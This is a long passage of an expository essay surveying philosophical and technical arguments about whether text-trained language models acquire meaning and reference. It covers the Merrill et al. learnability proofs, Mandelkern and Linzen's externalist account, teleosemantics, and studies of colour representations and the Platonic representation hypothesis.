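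Programmers, however, write tests. A project with a function called `doubled` may also contain the line `assertEquals(doubled(4), 8)`, which reports an error unless the two values are equal. Programmers usually publish code that passes its tests, so the second value is nearly always what the function returns. Predicting what comes after `assertEquals(doubled(4),` is therefore in effect the same task as running the function. A subtler clue is that code that looks up an item in a list nearly always uses a position that exists in the list, so the lookup gives some information about the result of the arithmetic that produced the position.

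Bender and Koller considered the tests, but argued that a learner could use them only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them, which would already be partial grounding. Michael finds this unconvincing, and he seems right, because a model can learn to predict tests as it does any other text, without being told they are special. He does see a different problem, which is that programmers don't choose test cases at random. If their habits are systematic enough, a learner that only reads may be unable to tell those habits from the rules of Java, whereas one that could run programs would try the cases nobody had written down. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks now lets models try such cases, and a model trained this way has learned from more than text.

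### Is 2+3 the same as 4+1?

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether tests of this kind could ever be enough. They gave the learner far more help than any collection of code would. The learner can choose any two expressions, e and e′, and any context κ (the text on either side), and find out whether the expressions have the same value there. This is written ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, where ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in κ. The learner can do this as often as it likes, but it never finds out what the value is.

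The learner's task is to *emulate* the language, which means giving each expression an internal stand-in that a program can compare with others. Given two stand-ins and any context where both expressions can occur, the program must determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The stand-ins don't need to be about anything.

Take a language of sums, written with the ten digits and a plus sign. The learner doesn't know what any of these symbols mean. It starts by listing all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, in a fixed order that happens to put the plus sign before the digits:

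+, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, ++, +0, …

To find a stand-in for 2+3, the learner goes down the list and asks whether 2+3 equals each string. The answer is no for +, which has no value by itself, and for 0 through 4. It is yes for 5, the seventh string, so the stand-in is 7. The searches for 4+1 and for 5 itself stop at the same string, so all three expressions get the stand-in 7, while 2+2 gets 6 because 4 is the sixth string. The search always ends, because if no earlier string matches, the learner reaches the expression it started with, which equals itself.

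The learner now has a perfect record of which sums are equal. The procedure works for any language in which each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property the researchers call strong transparency. They also extend the proof to other relations, such as entailment, if the learner can ask about those too. The proof shows only what is possible, since the search can be extremely slow. Finding the stand-in for 9999999999 would take more than 28 billion questions.

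Nothing in this procedure connects 7 with the number five. The learner has copied the pattern of sameness and difference among the expressions, which is all emulation requires. It could not use its stand-ins to count five apples, for much the same reason that Harnad's Chinese-Chinese dictionary would not help anyone find a horse.

### When the value depends on the context

In most programming languages, the same expression can have different values in different places. After `x = 2`, the expression `x + 6` is 8, and after `x = 5` it is 11. English pronouns similarly refer to different things in different contexts. The meaning of some languages of this kind can still be learned from text alone, but Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of them for which this is impossible.

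Each program in the family contains a number n and a function, `leq()`, that checks whether n is smaller than M. M is a constant of the language that could be any natural number or infinity, and the learner isn't told which. To emulate the language, the learner must be able to determine, for every n, whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

Suppose the learner asks about n = 1, n = 10 and n = 1,000, and the two expressions are equal each time. It would get these answers if M were infinite, but also if M were 1,001, in which case the two expressions would differ in every program where n is 1,001 or more. Asking about larger values of n doesn't help, because after any finite number of questions, a finite M just above the largest n tested would have produced the same answers as an infinite one. The learner ends up with the same stand-ins in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

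The researchers call emulation "uncomputable", meaning that no procedure can ask finitely many questions and then be right about every context in every language of the family. Anyone who knows M can run all the programs by comparing two numbers, and the researchers liken M to a cryptographic key. The learner fails because it lacks information, not speed or memory.

The proof is less specific to text than its title suggests. Someone who could run these programs and see their output, but not look up M, would face the same problem, since each run also reveals only whether one particular n is below M. The impossibility comes from requiring certainty about infinitely many cases after seeing finitely many, and observing the world doesn't generally provide that certainty either. The impossibility also disappears if n has an upper limit. If n never exceeds a million, the learner can determine all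 it needs to about M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range.

### Reading entailment off probabilities

A year later, in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved a result about entailment that is much more favourable to learning from text. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, as "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". Some philosophers think that understanding which sentences follow from which is a large part of understanding what they mean.

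They began with an unrealistically simple speaker, who picks at random among the true things to say. Suppose that John is equally likely to have one cat or two, and that the speaker can say "John has two cats", say "John has a cat", or stop. If John has two cats, each of the three options has probability 1/3. If he has one, the speaker can only say "John has a cat" or stop, with probability 1/2 each. The chance that a text begins with "two cats" and then "a cat" is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18. The chance that it begins with "two cats" said twice is also 1/18. They proved that these two probabilities are equal exactly when the first sentence entails the second. In the other direction, "a cat" followed by "two cats" has probability 1/18, but "a cat" said twice has probability 13/72, because it can also happen when John has only one cat.

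Real people do not pick truths at random. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers cooperate, by trying to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill and colleagues modelled this with a speaker whose probability of saying y after x goes up with the information y would add and down with its cost, such as its length. For such speakers they derived the following test, in which p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y, and p(x, stop) the probability that it consists of x alone:

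p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

The left side compares saying y after x with saying nothing more after x. The right side compares repeating y with saying nothing more after y. If x entails y, then y is as redundant after x as it is after itself, so the two sides are equal. Taking logarithms and subtracting the right side from the left gives a score that should be zero when x entails y.

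Suppose x is "I have two cats". The speaker might be 1,000 times more likely to stop after x than to add "I have a cat", and 1,000 times more likely to stop after "I have a cat" than to repeat it. Both ratios are then 0.001, so the score is zero. Now suppose the second sentence is "One is orange". If the speaker is only five times more likely to stop after x than to add it, but still 1,000 times more likely to stop after saying it than to repeat it, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.001, and the score is log 200, or about 5.3.

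The test assumes that speakers gain nothing from redundancy. Its imaginary listener takes in everything the first time, so a sentence that already follows from the earlier text is worth no more than a repetition. The researchers later had to correct the result because a score of zero doesn't guarantee entailment. Sentences that add information have positive scores and sentences that contradict the earlier text have very negative ones, so a sentence that nearly contradicts it can score zero.

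The proof assumes a model that knows the exact probability of every text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that if the probabilities came from counting sentences, the test would need about 10^10 sentences of training text to work on four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had. Ten-word sentences would need about 10^17, or ten million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the researchers doubted that this would make the test work, because people so rarely say a sentence twice in a row that training does little to make the model's estimate of p(y, y) accurate.

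Merrill led both the 2021 proof that meaning can be unlearnable from assertions and the 2022 proof that entailment can be recovered from the probabilities of texts. The two results are compatible. The 2022 proof assumes a model that has the exact probability of every text, which no finite number of questions could reveal. It also assumes that sentences have fixed meanings, much like the sums that the 2021 paper showed were learnable.

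### Real sentences, and a test that ran backwards

Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama. They took collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment and calculated each pair's score from the model's probabilities. The scores distinguished entailed pairs from the rest much better than chance, though far from perfectly, so the doubts of 2022 were too pessimistic. On the broad collections, models that predicted text better also tended to distinguish the pairs better. In one model the researchers tracked during training, this ability rose sharply after about a billion tokens.

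But entailed sentences were more likely to come next than the theory predicted, so high test scores, rather than low ones, indicated entailment. The test worked better in its original direction for only a few constructions, such as sentences joined by "and" or "or".

The researchers doubted the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy, so they looked for redundant sentences in books, news, reviews and Wikipedia. They took runs of six sentences and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. On fairly cautious assumptions, a speaker who always avoided redundancy should produce an entailed sixth sentence less than once in 20,000. The actual rate was about one in 400 on Wikipedia and one in 50 in a collection of news. Many of the entailed sentences were plain repetitions, as when a customer complained that his beer had a lemon in it and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others were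 summaries or conclusions, as when a reviewer spent several sentences on what was wrong with some oysters and then called them disappointing.

The researchers could not explain the reversal by assuming that speakers repeat themselves in case a listener missed something. When they adjusted the test for such speakers, the result was still reversed. They think a better explanation is that people often explain their conclusions. Giving the reasons first makes a conclusion easier to take in, and people like to state the conclusion even when it already follows from those reasons. This account is incomplete, and the researchers acknowledge that the models' errors in estimating probabilities might be responsible.

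The result still counts against the idea that a model trained to predict text learns nothing about meaning, though it is hard to say how much. A sentence that follows from another often shares its topic and some of its words, and a model could assign it a high probability for that reason. The researchers checked that sentence length did not explain the result, but that check does not rule out the effect of shared topic and words. However, the reversed test also worked on artificial sentence pairs built around particular constructions, such as "all" and "some", where shared vocabulary should matter less.

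### How real text differs from the text in the proofs

Real text is harder to learn meaning from than the proofs assume, for several reasons. A model in pretraining cannot choose two expressions and ask whether they are equal, because it sees only what people happened to write. People also lie, joke and write novels, and they mention unusual things more than obvious ones, so "pigs fly" may well be more common than "pigs walk". The value of an English word such as "that" can depend on what a speaker is pointing at, which the surrounding text may not reveal, however much of it there is. Text also comes from many people who disagree. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues considered a learner that is told two sentences are equivalent whenever at least one author would treat them as equivalent. Suppose two authors both reject the first sentence. The learner is told that the sentences are equivalent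 whether both authors reject the second or only one does, so even with unlimited questions it could not find out whether either author believes the second sentence.

Real text is also richer than the proofs assume. Besides assertions of equality, it contains definitions, explanations, arguments, answers to questions, and code posted with its output. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved that if every difference in meaning affects what people are likely to write, the exact probabilities of texts determine every relation of meaning among sentences, including entailment. They had no general method for extracting these relations and could not guarantee that a computable one exists.

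The impossibility proof also requires more of the learner than people achieve. A learner fails to emulate a language if it is wrong about one pair of expressions in one context, however remote, and the family of languages was designed to make it fail. Nobody designed English that way, and a child who gets a few words wrong for years still understands most of what she hears.

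## Do a model's words refer to things in the world?

A learner could master the patterns of a language and still produce words that refer to nothing, just as the stand-in 7 in the language of sums did not refer to the number five. Suppose a chatbot outputs the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel proved this, so the sentence looks false. But it is a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only if the word "Peano" refers to him. If the word refers to nobody, the output only looks like a mistake about Peano.

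Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of coming across a sentence about Peano. In one, ants crawling through the sand at a picnic happen to form the words. In the other, Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants have said nothing, even though anyone who reads English could interpret their trail. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the trail or the text message.

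### How people refer to things they could not identify

The obvious difference is that Luke has beliefs about Peano, but a name need not refer to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs. Suppose Luke first heard of Peano this morning, in an article consisting of one false sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He could not tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Luke's message is still plainly about Peano, and false. If the name referred to whoever best fitted his beliefs, the message would be about Gödel, and it would be true.

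Cases like this persuaded many philosophers of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke gave the best-known version in lectures published in 1980. In his example, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk about him to others. Eventually someone who overheard the name in a marketplace can use it to talk about the man, even if she can't remember where she heard it or say who he is. The name refers to him when she uses it because a chain of uses leads back to him.

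Hilary Putnam observed that many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has still said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does so because English speakers have long used the word for those trees, and because she defers to experts, using "beech" for whatever tree they use it for. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different substance from H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets believed the same things about what they called "water", yet they were talking about different liquids.

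Such cases are common in ordinary conversation. Most people who talk about Napoleon, electrons or black holes have never encountered them and would struggle to describe them accurately.

### Text with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to a familiar argument against language models. According to that argument, a model's words cannot refer because the model receives only strings of symbols, and the shape of a string does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that shape does not determine reference, but deny that the model receives only shapes. The people who wrote "Peano" in the training data were taking part in a practice that goes back to Peano, and that history can fix what the word refers to even if the model has no access to it. Luke has no access to that history either, and he is wrong about the part he thinks he knows. If a model trained on the sentence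 Luke read produces "Peano", its lack of contact with Peano should matter no more than Luke's.

Bender and Koller used their octopus to ask whether a learner could work out from text how words relate to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen ask instead whether the learner's words have that relation, even if the learner hasn't worked it out. The octopus's messages might be about coconuts even if it has no idea what a coconut is.

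A word's history alone shows little about the model that produces it, however. A photocopy of Luke's message also contains a word that refers to Peano, but nobody would credit the photocopier with any grasp of language. Mandelkern and Linzen address only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself does, and they do not claim to have proved that the words refer. They argue that the answer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man. They find it natural to say that chatbots do, since chatbots take part in conversation in fairly ordinary ways. If members of the community must also draw the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, that should not exclude models, since connections between words are what they learn best.

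Internalists about meaning reject the assumption that words refer to things. Noam Chomsky, for instance, has long held that it is people who refer to things, by using words. "London" can stand for a place, a population or a government, even within one sentence, and it is hard to find a single object that is all of these. If referring is something a person does with concepts and purposes, a model could inherit a word and its history without inheriting those concepts and purposes. Personal names are the hardest case for this view and the easiest for externalists, since "Peano" does seem to belong to one man whatever anyone has in mind. Rhee (2026) reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that the philosopher Koch defended a Kripkean argument for reference in models in 2025, making the case for names and some related terms. Even if the argument works for "Peano", it would not automatically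 extend to words like "justice" or "although".

### Does a speaker have to intend to refer?

Kripke's chain has a condition that may exclude models. He thought that someone who picks up a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person it came from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to use it as the name of a pet aardvark, that use of the word doesn't refer to the emperor.

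How much intention this takes is disputed. Reference cannot require Luke to intend to talk about whoever fits his beliefs about Peano, because then he would be talking about Gödel. It also cannot require conscious thoughts about how other people use the name, because small children refer to things without such thoughts. Mandelkern and Linzen think the most plausible requirement is an implicit intention to go along with the community's use. Luke has this intention and ants do not, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it.

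In favour of models having intentions, Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people readily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, and that a model may learn to represent writers' intentions because this helps it predict what they write. The second point is weaker than it looks, since a detective can work out what a burglar intends without intending it herself. Intending might also require consciousness, goals of one's own or some representation of oneself. Mandelkern and Linzen cite Gary Ostertag as denying that models have the relevant intention, and Ostertag (2025) also asks whether facts about a word's history ground its reference in the first place. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold instead that models are outside our speech community, but that their words refer anyway because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training data are intelligible.

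Mandelkern and Linzen end by imagining a man called Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and lets him reply by brainwave. He gradually becomes fluent, and one day writes that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Most people would say that he is talking about Peano, so the case shows that isolation alone does not prevent reference. But Izzy is human, and when he writes "Get me out of here!" he presumably wants to get out, so his case does not show that something without wants or intentions would refer too.

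Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, doubt that the human version of externalism is the right one to apply. They argue that philosophers developed the theory by studying only humans, and built in features that may matter only for humans. Their example is an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, and as a result she is denied a mortgage. Studying the network's weights will not explain why "550" is about her creditworthiness, just as studying the molecules in a banknote will not explain why it is worth anything. Both depend on how people made the thing and what they do with it. Cappelen and Dever want to remove what is peculiar to humans from an account like Kripke's, while keeping enough for it to still explain something. The question about intention then becomes whether it is essential to keeping a name attached to its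 bearer or is just how humans do it.

To decide what to strip out, Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Suppose Alex thinks he can judge people's character from their faces. He looks at Bea and forms several beliefs about her, all false, which happen to be true of a stranger in New Zealand. He is obviously thinking about Bea, but a theory that made as many of his beliefs true as possible would imply that he is thinking about the stranger. A theory that credited him with as much *knowledge* as possible would give the right answer, because he knows that Bea is in front of him. For AI, they recommend the theory that would give the most knowledge to the people interpreting the system. This seems to support the view that a chatbot's words refer, since readers who take "Paris" in its answer to mean Paris learn things about Paris. It does less to answer Harnad's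 worry, which was about meaning for the system itself and not for its readers.

### Information, and a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière address Harnad's worry by asking what would make a model's internal state *about* something, independently of anyone's interpretation. They draw their answer from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what mental states are about by what those states are for.

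On this account, a state must first carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. But almost everything carries information about something, and information alone leaves no room for error. Smoke from a theatre's smoke machine is not mistaken about anything, as a belief can be. So evolution, learning or training must also have preserved the state *because* it carried that information. For example, some cells in the brain's visual area V1 respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful. When one of them fires and there is no edge, it misrepresents in the sense that it fails at the job evolution kept it for.

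The history requirement is also relevant to the sceptic's question of why Othello-GPT's states should count as representing a board. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with the sceptic that matching structure isn't enough for reference, because it is too easy to find. They tentatively suggest that training on prediction preserved those states because they tracked positions in the game, and that this history makes the states about the game.

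Coelho Mollo and Millière think text-only models can meet the information requirement indirectly, because people who live in the world write about it and their text carries information about it. Few people have been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they learned of it from others. A model likewise learns about the world from others, through what they write. A critic can reply that people who have never seen uranium have at least seen metal and felt heat, whereas a text-only model has no such experience to build on. They concede that a model's complete dependence on human intermediaries makes it substantially different from the biological case, but not that it rules out reference.

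The requirement of selection is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token whether or not the text is true. If a document contains the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model does best by predicting it. But when human raters then rank the model's answers by truthfulness, its success depends on what the world is like, and training preserves the internal states that help the model describe it correctly. If the model later gives a false answer, it has failed at something training shaped it to do, so it can misrepresent the world.

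The argument has changed a little since the 2023 preprint, which also proposed that a few worked examples in a prompt could set a standard of truth for the length of the conversation. The final version, published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, states the requirement as a history of selection. In their post about it, Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their case mainly on further training. They also say that a model's states might be about features of the world that match no human concept, so even a model that refers might not refer to what its words suggest.

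One problem with Coelho Mollo and Millière's appeal to human feedback is that raters reward what they believe, and they are sometimes wrong. If every rater thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, training will favour the states that produce that claim. It is then unclear whether training selected those states for carrying information about the wall or about the raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a representation need not be accurate, since prey animals often react to predators that are not there. But the raters' opinions would explain the reward in every case, while the facts would explain it only when the raters are right. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as writing code that must pass a test, avoids this difficulty because the reward doesn't depend on raters' opinions, but these tasks cover a much smaller part of the world.

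Wojciech Kryszak raised a different objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post. Engineers also tune simple industrial controllers, such as oven thermostats, until their internal states produce the right behaviour. If selection for success is enough to make internal states about the world, these controllers would seem to qualify too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could perhaps accept that, because they say that having states about the world does not require a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding then achieves, if it is not evidence of understanding. It makes it possible for a model to be wrong about the world, which the ants could not be, but it does not show that the model grasps what it is wrong about.

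### Why a camera or a body might not help

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model needs neither access to images nor a robot's body for its words to refer to things, since feedback can supply what a text-only model needs. They also argue that neither is sufficient, although people often assume that a model with either one is grounded by definition.

To show the second point, they imagine the sensorigraph, an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Engineers fit it to millions of people and train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. This network would link "dog" to barking, fur and the movements of throwing a stick, far more richly than any text-only model could. But it would still only predict records of other people's contact with the world. Its words would have sensorimotor grounding, but it would remain an open question whether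 "dog" referred to dogs.

Real systems show the same gap. In SayCan, a 2022 robotics project, a language model breaks "bring me an apple" into steps and other software moves the robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the apple arrived, so the robot's success or failure did not shape the model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with a 2020 experiment in a virtual room. A program looked at an unfamiliar object and received the text "This is a dax". The experimenters then shuffled the objects, asked for a dax, and rewarded the program for fetching the right one. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that "dax" refers to the virtual object in this case. They see the same link between perception, action and success in the training of recent robot models such as Gemini Robotics.

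They are less convincing about CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with captions. They hold that nothing in this training gives CLIP's states the function of representing the world correctly. But to match "a dog on a beach" with the right photograph, a network has to respond to the patterns that dogs produce in photographs. If training a model to predict moves can select for states that track an Othello position, it is hard to see why training one to match captions could not select for states that track dogs.

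### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it. People connected their words to the world by perceiving it, acting in it and answering to one another for what they said, and models exploit the resulting text. A person who says "snow is white" can relate the sentence to snow itself, but a model, on this view, can relate it only to other sentences. If some of a model's internal states track the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière claim, Floridi and colleagues think the model has inherited those connections from people and cannot ground anything itself.

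They set this out in a diagram of two routes from a person's situation, h, to claims about the world. On the human route the person consults reliable texts and interprets them, and a separate arrow represents direct experience of the world. On the other route the person prompts a model and interprets its output, and the model has no arrow of experience. Write P_human(h) for the claims that a well-informed person could draw from the texts, and P_AI(h) for the claims that a reader draws from the output. The model succeeds when

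P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that the output contains nothing that the texts would not support. Anything extra counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. When someone asks the customer-service chatbot of the payments company Klarna how to write some Python code and gets a correct answer, the definition counts this as a failure, because the company's service documents do not cover Python.

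This is a useful definition of reliability, but it does not test reference. Floridi and colleagues drew the diagram without an arrow of experience for the model, so it shows their claim but cannot prove it. Externalists can accept the diagram, because Luke has no experience of Peano either, and he too inherited his connection to Peano from other people. Floridi and colleagues have a better reply, which is that humans give reasons for what they say. People can ask Luke to defend what he said and hold him responsible if it was careless, whereas Floridi and colleagues argue that a model adjusts to a reward without treating it as a reason. If taking responsibility is part of referring, a shared history is not enough for a model's words to refer.

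Rhee, a physicist, defends a position between these two. He argues that models lack human reference but may have a derivative kind that comes from human language. He treats reference as an organised set of abilities to use a name, which he calls a referential profile, rather than a single link between a word and a thing. Referring to Paris, for example, involves being able to tell the French city from Paris, Texas, accept correction after calling it the capital of Germany, and recognise it under another description. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, whereas a model can only pick up the traces that such profiles leave in text.

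He also describes how training could separate one profile from another. After each prediction, training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose the model has read a passage about the Louvre up to "in Paris," and the next word is "France". If the model gave "France" a probability of 0.90 and "Texas" 0.02, training raises the score of "France" in proportion to 0.10 and lowers the score of "Texas" in proportion to 0.02. When "Texas" follows "in Paris," in a passage about cattle ranches, training raises the score of "Texas" and lowers the score of "France". The model can predict both words well only if the rest of the passage affects how it processes "Paris".

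As evidence that such profiles exist, Rhee cites experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal states, including the work on Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature. In a 2022 study of the language model BERT, Dai and colleagues looked for individual units that contribute to particular facts, such as a country's capital. The more active these units were, the more strongly the model expressed the fact, and the researchers tried changing them to update or erase it. Rhee thinks the model cannot merely be recognising one phrase, because different wordings can lead to the same fact. This is good evidence of organisation inside the model, but it does not show whether that organisation concerns Paris or only the way people write about Paris. For that, Rhee too relies on the history of the words.

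### What would count as evidence

On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, testing how much a model knows about Peano would be pointless, since Luke knows nothing about him and still refers to him. Tests would have to look for the implicit intention to use a name as others do. For example, one could take a model that has learned only Luke's false sentence and tell it that someone else proved the theorem. Luke would keep using the name for Peano and give up the belief that Peano proved it. A model that kept the belief and applied the name to Gödel would be using "Peano" as an abbreviation for "whoever proved it". Passing the test would be some evidence that the model has the intention, although a sceptic could say that it was imitating how people respond to correction.

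On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, researchers would need to find a state inside the model that tracks some fact, show that changing it changes the output, and show that training preserved it because it tracked the fact. Researchers have done the first two with Othello-GPT. To test the third, they could train some copies of a model with raters who share a particular false belief and other copies with raters who know the truth, then compare them. If a state followed the raters' opinion wherever that opinion differed from the truth, that would suggest that feedback had selected the state for tracking opinion.

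Floridi and colleagues are less clear about what would count as grounding. They write that a system would be partly grounded if it developed its own causal connections to the world, for instance by acting in a limited environment or by processing images. But they deny that existing robots and image models qualify, because these systems process digital representations and do not experience anything. Human brains also process signals, which come from the eyes and skin, so the objection must rest on experience. Floridi and colleagues do not propose a way to test for that.

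If externalism is right, even a perfect set of experiments on a model could not establish what its words refer to. Suppose engineers on Earth and on Twin Earth trained identical models on text that was the same word for word. The two models would give the same answers and contain the same numbers. But if their words refer at all, "water" would refer to H₂O in one and XYZ in the other, and researchers could tell which was which only from the history of the text.

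## Can the relations among words capture what they mean?

A word's history may determine what it refers to, but people also know what words mean, and much of that knowledge is about how things are connected. Anyone who knows what a postage stamp is knows about letters, payment and delivery. According to conceptual role semantics, a theory from the philosophy of mind, such connections give a concept its meaning. A concept's role is its place among other concepts, including the inferences it permits, such as the step from "this letter has no stamp" to "it may not arrive". If the theory is right, a text-only model could have much of what matters for meaning, because it learns from the connections between words.

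### Concepts with nothing to point at

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) used this theory to answer Bender and Koller, who they think assumed, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. Many meaningful expressions have no referent anyone could point to. "Justice" and "wit" are abstract, an aphid-sized accordion doesn't exist, and a perpetual motion machine couldn't exist. San Francisco has no king, yet people can work out that if it had one, he would live somewhere grand.

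Even when a word has a referent, its meaning can differ from that referent. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both name Venus, but people once took them for different objects. "Treaty" seems to refer to a signed piece of paper, yet a treaty stays in force if someone burns the paper. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as an online record, and intelligent ants might use a pheromone as one. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things the word refers to cannot fix the concept. Roughly, a stamp is whatever you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

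Their clearest example is the physics equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people who use it can say little about what force and mass ultimately are, but their thoughts about it still have meaning.

On this view, we can tell what a model's states mean only from how they relate to one another, not from the model's training data or design. Piantadosi and Hill think text contains clues to the right relations because people's concepts produced it, much as the moon's movements contain clues to the gravity that produced them. They do not claim that models have everything people have. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and say the octopus lacks the part of the concept "coconut" that covers what coconuts look like. They compare the octopus to people before modern chemistry, who meant something by "water" without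 knowing it was H₂O.

These examples show that there is more to meaning than reference, but not that a speaker could do without reference entirely. People can imagine an aphid-sized accordion because they already know about aphids and accordions, just as Harnad's learner understands "zebra" through horses and stripes. Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relations lets a person work out what a word refers to. This works for stamps, but only if the person can already recognise a letter.

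### How colour gets into text

A text-only model has never been shown anything red, but it can learn something about how colours relate from the way people write about coloured things. "Red" and "orange" both turn up near "sunset", "flames" and "rust", while "blue" turns up near "sky" and "sea". Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, adopt Anders Søgaard's general explanation that words people use together tend to refer to things people experience together. People blind from birth also know a good deal about how colours relate.

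To test whether a model has picked up the pattern, researchers need a measure of how different two colours look. They often use CIELAB, which gives each colour three numbers for its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Distances in this space roughly follow perceived differences. For the pure red, orange and blue of a computer screen, the simplest version of the measure puts red and orange about 61 apart, red and blue 176, and orange and blue 199. A model's vectors fit this pattern if "red" is closer to "orange" than to "blue", and "orange" and "blue" are the farthest apart. The vectors can point in any direction, because only the distances between them matter.

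Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, made this comparison for common colour words and found a modest but statistically significant match, closer for warm colours than for cool ones. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, then tested whether a model could use such structure. They gave text-only models a few examples that tied words such as "left" to positions in a simple world, such as a grid, written out as text. The largest model could then apply related words, such as "right", that were not in the examples.

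Newer and larger models do not match perceived colour much better. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested five text-only models and one that also takes images, using colour descriptions that people had written in several languages. For each layer of a model, they made a table of how similar every pair of colours was in the model, K, and another of how similar the same pairs were in CIELAB, L. After centring both tables on zero and scaling them to the same overall size, they computed

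score = Σ K_ij L_ij,

which is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated. The scores ran from about 0 to 0.2. They peaked in the early layers, sometimes in the word vectors that enter the network before any processing, and had usually fallen by about 80 per cent by the last layer. When the researchers instead compared a model's table for one language with its table for another, the scores were much higher, from 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared between languages, and not the geometry of colour perception.

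The conclusion is reasonable, but it may understate how much information about colour the models contain. Some of the descriptions were as obscure as "garden's darkest night", and people who had only those words would also struggle to pick the right shade. The best scores were between 0.31 and 0.41 for English descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", and 0.10 or less for the rest. The last layers also prepare the next word, so there is little reason for them to preserve how similar two colours look. A probe on an early layer of Mistral-7B could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy, so the model had that information even though the overall layout of its colours was a poor match for human vision.

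### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If text and images both reflect the same world, a network trained on one might end up organised like a network trained on the other. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that this is happening, and that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of things on a cave wall; the training data correspond to the shadows.

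Their theoretical argument is about how often things occur together. The pointwise mutual information of two events a and b is

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Suppose that 2 per cent of scenes contain snow, 1 per cent contain a sledge, and 0.5 per cent contain both. If snow and sledges were unrelated, only 0.02 per cent of scenes would contain both. They actually occur together 25 times as often, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 25, or about 3.2. Counting snow and sledges in photographs would give the same PMI as counting the words "snow" and "sledge" in captions, provided that each scene had exactly one photograph and one caption, and both included everything in the scene. Some common training methods push the vectors for two items towards reproducing their PMI, so networks trained on photographs and on captions should end up with the same arrangement of vectors.

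Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They used a vision model to find each picture's ten nearest neighbours and a language model to find its caption's ten nearest neighbours, then counted how many matched. Better language models produced more matches with the vision model.

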